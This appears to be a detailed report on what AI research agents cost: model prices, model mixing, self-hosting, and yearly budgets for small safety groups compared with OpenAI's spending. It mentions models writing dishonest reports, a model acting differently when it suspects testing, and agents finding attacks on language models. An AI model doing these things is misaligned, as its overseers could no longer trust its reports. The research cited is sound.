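Ergo is almost eight times cheaper than Opus when a program checks the work. When a postdoc checks it, the two models cost the same at about 54 minutes of checking per run. If checking takes longer than that, Opus is cheaper because the postdoc has fewer failures to read.

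The tenfold gap in cost per run also varies with the task. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien had Ergo and Opus each turn a podcast transcript into a summary with verified links. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus $1.04, a three- to fivefold difference. Ergo's summary had 20 verified links and Opus's had 32. Ergo also included a personal topic about the guest without asking, whereas Opus asked first.

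Speed affects the bill when an agent leaves rented GPUs idle. Ergo took 14 minutes per task in Amazon's test, and Opus took about 50. If the agent held eight H200s at $3.62 each per hour for the whole time, the extra 36 minutes would cost about $17, more than Opus's tokens cost. Cheap models aren't always fast, though. Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Claude Fable 5 in a test by Artificial Analysis (2026).

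### Mixing strong and cheap models

A strong model can plan the project, hand out small tasks and review the results. Muse Ember is meant to do the small tasks. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists tool calls, coding subtasks and extracting information from documents among the model's uses. Ember has less knowledge than similar models, but it declined to answer 64% of the questions in a knowledge test instead of guessing, which is useful in a model that reads papers.

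Each helper should start with its own short history, because switching models in the middle of a run loses the cache. Suppose Fable 5.2 spends 60 turns planning and reviewing, and eight helpers take 30 turns each, so the total is still 300 turns. If the helpers also run on Fable, the cost falls from $18 to about $11.70 because the histories are shorter. If they run on Ergo, it falls to about $3.25, or about $5.60 if Fable has to redo two of the eight subtasks. The bigger risk is that Fable accepts a wrong result and bases later work on it.

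Commercial products that mix models have cut costs by up to about half. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) tested a system that chooses among several models for each coding task. The system scored two points lower than Opus 5.5 in Claude Code but cost $5.59 per task instead of $11.42. Devin Fusion, which paired Opus with OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, cost $8.00.

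Most of these savings seem to come from using fewer tokens. Copilot Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Opus alone and 30% fewer than Devin Fusion, while all three systems cost about 78 cents per million tokens. A group that builds its own mix of models should measure total tokens, since a cheap helper model that needs long instructions and several attempts may save nothing.

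If a program can test the results reliably, a group can instead try the cheap model on everything and send only the failures to the strong one. On Amazon's figures, this would cost $1.41 per task for Ergo, plus $14.10 for Opus on each of the 34.6% of tasks Ergo fails. The average would be $6.29 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus alone, and this approach should solve at least as many tasks. The real saving would be somewhat smaller because the tasks Ergo fails are probably harder and take Opus longer.

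### Running a model on the group's own GPUs

The cost of running an open-weight model depends on how busy the machine is:

**cost per million tokens = machine cost per hour / millions of tokens served per hour**

CERIT-SC, the computing centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, runs open-weight models that students and researchers can use for free. CERIT-SC's Lukáš Hejtmánek told e-INFRA CZ, the national research infrastructure, that the service had processed about 315 billion tokens between January 1 and July 14, 2026. That is an average of 67 million tokens an hour. The same use would have cost about $222,000 at commercial prices, or 70 cents per million tokens.

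The table assumes that eight H200s, rented for about $29 an hour, could serve at most 100 million tokens an hour. The actual rate depends on the model and how much of the text is cached, so a group would have to measure it.

| Use of the machine | Tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 million | $0.29 |
| Masaryk's average load | 67 million | $0.43 |
| Break-even with commercial prices | 41 million | $0.70 |
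| One-tenth | 10 million | $2.90 |

A small group would find it hard to keep the machine busy. Masaryk had 2,392 registered users. A nonprofit with 12 staff who used the models at the same rate per person would average about 340,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $86 per million tokens.

Buying the hardware lowers the hourly cost but commits the group for years. Hejtmánek says one Nvidia DGX, a ready-made GPU server, costs more than half a million dollars. He estimates that Masaryk's equipment could pay for itself in about two years at current use. At half that use, it would take at least four years. The university also has to pay for electricity, cooling and staff.

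Agents use far more tokens than people who chat with a model, but most of those tokens are cached and very cheap to buy. The 300-turn run costs $2.20 on Ergo. If it takes three hours, that is 73 cents an hour, so a $29-an-hour machine breaks even only if it keeps about 40 agents working all the time. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, breaking even would take more than 300 agents.

The machine might not have enough memory for that many agents. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (Fried 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Stored at four bits each, they take up about 550 gigabytes, roughly half the memory of eight H200s, and the agents' histories have to fit in the rest. Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the recommended set-up as 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which would cost at least $230 an hour at the H200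 price.

Free GPU time changes the cost comparison only slightly. An ACCESS Explore allocation of 3,000 GPU-hours would run eight GPUs for about 16 days, and the group's experiments would need some of those hours. For most small groups, it is cheaper to pay per token for an open-weight model and keep the GPUs for experiments, or to use a shared university service if one exists.

### When the cheaper model costs more

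Cheap models fall furthest behind expensive ones on long tasks. Opus passed 1.3 times as many of Amazon's ordinary software tasks as Ergo, a cheaper model, but 2.9 times as many of the long ones.

Small differences in reliability have this effect because errors accumulate. A model that makes a fatal mistake on one step in 200 finishes a 300-step task only 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). With one fatal mistake per 1,000 steps, it finishes 74% of the time. These success rates are close to Ergo's and Fable's scores on the long tasks. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a model that does well on hour-long tasks may be a poor choice for a three-day project.

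When more runs fail, the group also pays for more checking per accepted result. Suppose a long run costs $100 on Opus and $10 on Ergo, and a postdoc needs three hours to check each one. At the pass rates in Amazon's test, an accepted result costs about $390 with Opus and $710 with Ergo, including the postdoc's time. The group would do better to split the project into short pieces that it can test separately, and use Ergo for those.

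Dishonest write-ups increase the amount of checking a group has to do. Lee and colleagues tested three open-weight models, and none passed their honesty check. But all three were older than Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, so a group considering either of those should test the honesty of its write-ups during the pilot.

Some safety research also has to use the strongest models because it is about them. A study of whether Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested can't study Ergo instead. But the agent that writes the test code and sorts the replies can run on a cheaper model, so the group pays Fable's prices only for the answers it is studying. The group can also debug the whole experiment on Ergo first.

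Even where a cheap model works well, it lowers only part of the total cost. In the deception run from Anthropic's August study, for example, GPUs made up more than half of the estimated cost.

### When open weights are worth having

Open weights are a good choice for experiments that others need to repeat, because companies withdraw models from their APIs. Moonshot plans to retire its K2 models by the end of December 2026, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. DeepSeek has already retired V4 Flash and replaced it with V4.1 Flash. Yotta Labs notes that DeepSeek's API still accepts the old name, so a script written for V4 Flash could keep running but return answers from V4.1 Flash. An experiment under way during the change might then mix the two models without producing an error message.

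A group that has downloaded the weights can run the same model for as long as it has suitable hardware. If it pays a host to run the model instead, it should record which host it used. Several companies run Ergo in a compressed four-bit format, and one limits the context window to 262,000 tokens instead of about a million. Either difference could change the results.

Privacy is another reason to use open-weight models. Prompts and answers at Masaryk don't have to leave the academic network, and Hejtmánek says this may be the only legally and ethically acceptable option for some projects. A group that needs its data to stay in Europe but has no such service can pay a European host such as LLMBase. LLMBase's *Kimi K3* page lists the model at $4 for input and $18 for output, compared with $3 and $15 from Moonshot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.40 and $1.40 on LLMBase, more than twice DeepSeek's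 own off-peak price.

Research on a model's internals also needs open weights, but a small model is usually enough to develop a method, so groups can avoid the cost of hosting a model the size of Ergo.

Licences differ but rarely stop academic work. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Models by DeepSeek* (2026) lists V4.1 Flash under the permissive MIT licence. Ergo's licence allows people to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model under an acceptable use policy, which safety researchers should read before training the model to misbehave. Kimi K3 has its own licence, and groups should check it before publishing a modified version.

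### Waiting for lower prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 costs $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. Muse Ember scores 36 on the Intelligence Index, only one point lower, and costs about a twelfth as much for input and less than an eighth as much for output. Ergo scored 65.4 on AI SWE, compared with 40.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran Anthropic's August study. A group that would have been satisfied with Opus 4.8 in the summer may now be able to use an open-weight model.

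New models can also cost more than the ones they replace. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for K3, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July. K3.1 Pro followed three months later at $10. A group that budgets for steadily falling prices could therefore run short of money if it always moves to the newest model.

Waiting for a cheaper model saves little when a group is paying staff in the meantime. A group that expected to spend $3,000 on K3 in July could have waited until October and paid $2,000 for the same number of tokens on K3.1 Pro. The $1,000 saved would cover 22 hours of a postdoc's time, so waiting would have saved money overall only if the postdoc lost less than three days of work. Waiting makes more sense when the bill is larger, but GPU rental prices have been rising, so a project that spends most of its money on experiments could end up paying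 more.

A group can often get much of the saving immediately by accepting a slightly weaker model. In May 2026, the coding company Cursor released Composer 2.5. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) gave it 62 points on a coding index, at $0.44 per task for the fast version. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 and cost $4.10 per task. A group whose pilot worked on Composer could start without paying about nine times as much for four more points or waiting for a cheaper model to match Opus.

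The best work to postpone is large batches of model queries that no other work depends on, such as running a finished benchmark on ten more models. A group can develop the benchmark now with a cheap model, then run the full set of queries just before it needs the results for the paper.

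## What groups of different sizes can run in a year

A doctoral student with $5,000 a year for agents can pay for one small study and a repeat. A nonprofit with $300,000 could pay for a project about the size of Anthropic's August study. Money will usually limit what the student can do, while the nonprofit may be limited by how many people it has to check the results.

### Three yearly budgets

The budgets below are illustrative. The student has slightly more than the $4,000 a year that the CAREER grant left for agents. The lab has five researchers and several grants. The nonprofit has 12 staff, eight of them researchers, and about as much money for agents as the nonprofit in the earlier grant example.

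| | Doctoral student | University lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget for agents | $5,000 | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Agent-hours at $4, inference only | 1,250 | 3,750 | 75,000 |
| Agent-hours at $22, all-in | about 230 | about 680 | about 13,600 |
| One agent running nonstop, at $4 | 52 days | 5 months | 8.6 years |
| One agent running nonstop, at $22 | 9 days | 4 weeks | 19 months |

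The $4 rate, from Anthropic's August study, suits a group that has free GPUs or only queries models. The $22 rate, from the April study, includes model training.

### Credits, free GPUs and more expensive models

Agent-hours don't show how many studies a group can finish, so the next table gives the number of projects each group could afford. Each project is the size of the August study's deception run and costs about $2,140 ($960 for 240 agent-hours of inference and $1,180 for 326 GPU-hours).

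| | Doctoral student | University lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group pays for everything | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| It pays for everything and uses Fable 5.2 | 1 | 5 | 114 |
| It has $50,000 in donated credits | 4 | 12 | 163 |
| It has a free GPU allocation | 5 | 15 | 178 |
| It has both credits and an allocation | 13 | 47 | 201 |

The credits are Anthropic's largest research award and can't be spent on GPUs. The allocations are the three standard ACCESS sizes: Explore for the student, Discover for the lab and Accelerate for the nonprofit. In the table, we assume that an H100 can replace an H200.

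Free support helps the smallest groups most. Credits and an allocation together raise the student's total from two projects to 13, but raise the nonprofit's by less than half. Credits alone help the student much less, because the student would run out of money for GPUs after using under $4,000 of the $50,000.

The Fable row assumes $6 per agent-hour, the cost of the 300-turn run. If the model reasoned at length before every step, the rate would be about $14, and the nonprofit could afford only 66 projects. A higher token price doesn't always mean a higher bill. GPT-6 Astra was 2.5 times as expensive per token as GPT-5.6 Sol in September, but the two cost about the same on coding-agent tests, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (2026). The only reliable way to compare the models' costs is to run a pilot on each.

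A group may also get more for its money by spending some of it late in the year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If that continued and applied to research agents, $2,500 the student held back for six months would buy what costs about $8,900 today. But the estimate comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and it covers only the cost of the model. GPU rental prices have been rising, so a project like the deception study would save much less.

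### How much work a group can check

The number of agent-hours a group can use also depends on how quickly its staff can check the results:

**agent-hours a group can check = staff hours for checking × length of a run / hours to check a run**

Suppose each researcher spends 500 hours a year, a quarter of their working time, checking runs, and each run lasts 48 hours. A run with a clear score might take three hours to check, while an open-ended one, in which someone has to judge the idea and the evidence, might take 24.

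| | Doctoral student | University lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours it can check, scored work | 8,000 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| Agent-hours it can check, open-ended work | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| First limit, scored work with free GPUs | money for tokens | money for tokens | checking |
| First limit, scored work at $22 an hour | money for GPUs | money for GPUs | money for GPUs |
| First limit, open-ended work with free GPUs | checking | money for tokens | checking |

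If the nonprofit used all 75,000 agent-hours on scored work, checking the results would take about 4,700 hours and cost $281,000 in salaries, almost as much as the agents. For open-ended work, checking would take 37,500 hours, more than the 24,000 hours its 12 staff work in a year. The nonprofit should therefore hire another researcher before it buys more tokens for open-ended work.

These limits are less strict when a program can reliably rank the results, because people then need to read only the best few. They are stricter for a group new to agents that doesn't yet know which mistakes to look for.

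Account limits could stop the two smaller groups even sooner. The student's deception project would use $960 of inference in two days, but Anthropic's Start tier allows only $500 a month. If the lab spent its whole budget on tokens, it would average $1,250 a month, above the Build tier's $1,000 cap. Both should ask for a higher cap before reserving GPUs.

### What each budget supports

The student's $5,000 suits one narrow question whose results can be scored automatically, such as whether a training method makes a small open-weight model less deceptive. Five 300-turn pilot runs on Fable 5.2 would cost about $90. The main project and one repeat would bring the total to about $4,400, leaving $600 for mistakes. A study that only queries models needs no GPUs, so the student could spend the whole budget on about 275 300-turn runs.

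A subscription would make the $5,000 last longer. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover usage that would cost up to $14,000 at API prices. A student who writes and debugs the experiment on a subscription can keep most of the money for GPUs and overnight runs.

The lab could finish about two such studies a year, at $6,000 to $8,000 each, including pilots and repeats. It could not pay for Anthropic's April study, in which the main team of agents alone cost $18,000. It could develop one benchmark like *Proof of Time*, which cost $11,364, but would have little left for anything else. If the lab's members shared one agent program and one set of tests, each new study would need fewer pilot runs.

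The nonprofit could run a whole research program. Studying all ten alignment failures from the August study, with four runs of each project, would cost about $86,000. Two week-long tests on larger models, at the scale Anthropic used, would add about $104,000. That would leave $110,000 of its $300,000 for pilots, failed ideas and comparisons between companies' models. It could instead give each of its eight researchers $37,500 to spend freely, but then no researcher could afford a large-model test alone.

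### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much the company's research staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. The nonprofit's entire budget would pay for two people's inference at the median rate.

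The gap has widened since then. OpenAI put median use per researcher in October at $2,400 a day (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). At that rate, $300,000 would pay for half of one researcher's use for a year. Some researchers use up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

| | Per person per day | Per person over 250 days |
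|---|---|---|
| University lab of five | $12 | $3,000 |
| Doctoral student | $20 | $5,000 |
| Nonprofit with 12 staff | $100 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI median, mid-August | over $600 | over $150,000 |
| OpenAI median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI 90th percentile, mid-August | over $7,000 | over $1.75 million |
| OpenAI's heaviest users | up to $23,000 | up to $5.75 million |

OpenAI's heavy use is recent. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's use is near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It climbs steeply from late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The nonprofit's $100 a day is therefore about what the median OpenAI researcher used in May. Outside groups may find it hard to catch up, because the value of this use has recently been growing much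 faster than any grant (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

The nonprofit looks much closer to OpenAI when measured in hours. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The nonprofit's 75,000 agent-hours and 24,000 staff working hours give the same ratio.

However, an agent-hour at OpenAI seems to cost far more than $4. At least a tenth of the staff each used over $7,000 a day, and another 40% each used over $600, so the average was at least $940 per person. Dividing this by 24.8 agent-hours gives about $38 an hour for inference alone. This is a rough estimate, and OpenAI doesn't explain the high cost. Its researchers may use more expensive models, let them reason for longer, or pay for faster responses. At $38 an hour, the nonprofit could afford only 7,900 agent-hours.

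### Why the comparison is inexact

OpenAI's dollar figures are the list prices of the tokens its staff used. The Rundown AI notes that they don't show what OpenAI pays to run the models. OpenAI probably pays less, since list prices normally include a profit. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, thinks it is mostly untrue that AI companies sell tokens below cost. Staff use also takes up computing capacity that OpenAI could sell to customers or use for experiments.

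OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A project manager may hardly use agents, while an infrastructure engineer may run several all day, so a typical scientist at OpenAI may use more or less than the median.

Heavy use of agents doesn't necessarily produce more research. OpenAI says that in the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23% and 13% in March. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the improvement. Some still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

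Results also vary with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, the software that runs finished models. A small group could get good value from an agent that monitors its training jobs overnight, even if it would not trust the agent to rewrite its core software.

Even a large rise in agent use may speed up research only modestly. OpenAI's agent runtime per researcher had risen elevenfold by October, but nobody has reported a similar rise in the pace of research. At a different company, Anthropic, METR found that scores on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of this.

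OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The nonprofit could not get the same level of agent use by making that trade. If it gave up five of its 12 staff for three months, it would save $150,000. The other seven could then spend about $340 a day each on agents, just over half of OpenAI's August median.

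### A month with a hundred agents

A very small team can spend $1.3 million on agents in 30 days. Peter Steinberger ran up that bill, which OpenAI paid, by running about 100 copies of Codex. The Next Web reports that three people oversaw the agents, which reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

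If the agents ran nonstop, they worked 72,000 hours that month. Even at ordinary speed, that many hours would have used nearly all of the nonprofit's $300,000 for the year, which buys 75,000 hours at $4 an hour.

Three people could not have checked that much open-ended research. If checking each 48-hour run took 24 hours, the total would have been 36,000 hours, and three full-time staff work about 500 hours in a month. Software maintenance is easier to oversee because tests catch some errors and a bad change can be reversed. Steinberger called the return on the money "pretty high", but The Next Web gives no measure of what the agents achieved.

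### What the Navier–Stokes result cost

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started.

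OpenAI has not published an exact cost. On a call with reporters, its executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Three rough calculations give similar or higher figures:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 880,000 agent-hours at $4 | $3.5 million |
| 880,000 agent-hours at $22 | $19 million |
| 130 billion output tokens at $50 per million | $6.5 million, before input |

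The first two rows are calculated as if all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours. Some probably worked less, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. The $22 rate is also too high for this kind of work, because it includes the cost of training models, and searching for a proof doesn't require training.

The last row is based on *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), which valued the 300 billion output tokens from all the problems OpenAI tried at $15 million, using GPT-6 Astra's prices at the time. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the same prices. If input raised the cost by the same proportion as in the 300-turn run with long reasoning, the Navier–Stokes total would be about $9.5 million. OpenAI used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the real price is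 unknown. None of these figures include the cost of training the model.

At $6.5 million, the result would cost almost 22 times the nonprofit's annual agent budget. But in the same project, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The nonprofit could afford that work, which took up to 5,000 agent-hours and would cost $20,000 to $110,000 at the two rates.

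The nonprofit could not have counted on such a result, though. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and several others without knowing which ones its agents could solve. A group with enough money for only one attempt would have had to choose the right problem in advance. It also could not have bought access to the model at any price.

### Can outside groups compete?

In *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, Cutts (2026) worried that success in mathematics may come to depend on who can pay for the most computing. Axios raised the related concern that companies selling research tools to scientists can also compete with those scientists, using far greater resources.

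The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how this could happen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, and made a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI heard rumours of a solution on September 1, launched its agents, and had its own proof by September 5. It says it didn't see the pair's work and that the two approaches differ significantly. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending.

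A small group could therefore have a good idea first and still not be the first to publish it. It also has to wait for new models, while OpenAI's staff can learn to use a model before outsiders can buy it. The Rundown AI sees this early access, combined with large inference budgets, as a potential advantage for the leading companies.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety within two or three years, and that automated research is the obvious way to use large sums quickly. The lower figure would pay for more than 3,000 agent budgets the size of the nonprofit's.

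Others think useful safety research is already affordable. Cirstea argues in a forum comment that many kinds of automated safety research need far less computing than work on making models more capable, so agents can make more attempts for the same money. Cirstea considers Anthropic's April study and *Claudini*, in which agents discovered new methods of attacking language models, stronger than any published result from automated capabilities research. However, companies may not publish their best capabilities results, and capabilities research is often easier to automate because it has clearer scores.

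*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that many safety processes people have already designed are ready to be automated, but is much more doubtful about automating the research itself, including the ideas. Agents have improved since the post appeared, but the distinction is still a useful guide for a small budget. A lab that has already designed a good test for deception can have agents run it on many models and look for failures. If the lab asks the agents to invent the test as well, it will need more attempts and more expert time to judge them.

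OpenAI's experience suggests that money doesn't remove the need for good ideas and careful checking. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its researchers' agents write. Researchers sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development and credited them to people, although they said Codex helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

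Whether a group is priced out depends mostly on the project. Outside groups can't expect to win where success depends on running thousands of attempts in parallel, or to do research that requires an unreleased model or repeated training of a very large one. They can afford many experiments on small models and most tests of models already for sale. For that work, the student would still benefit from every extra thousand dollars, but the nonprofit would often gain more from another person who can choose good questions and recognise a wrong answer.

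Outside groups can also choose questions that the companies have less reason to pursue. A company may be reluctant to publish a test in which its own model does worse than a competitor's, but a nonprofit doesn't have this conflict unless it depends on that company for money or credits. A comparison with fifty 300-turn runs on each of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would cost about $3,000 to $3,400, which even the student could afford.
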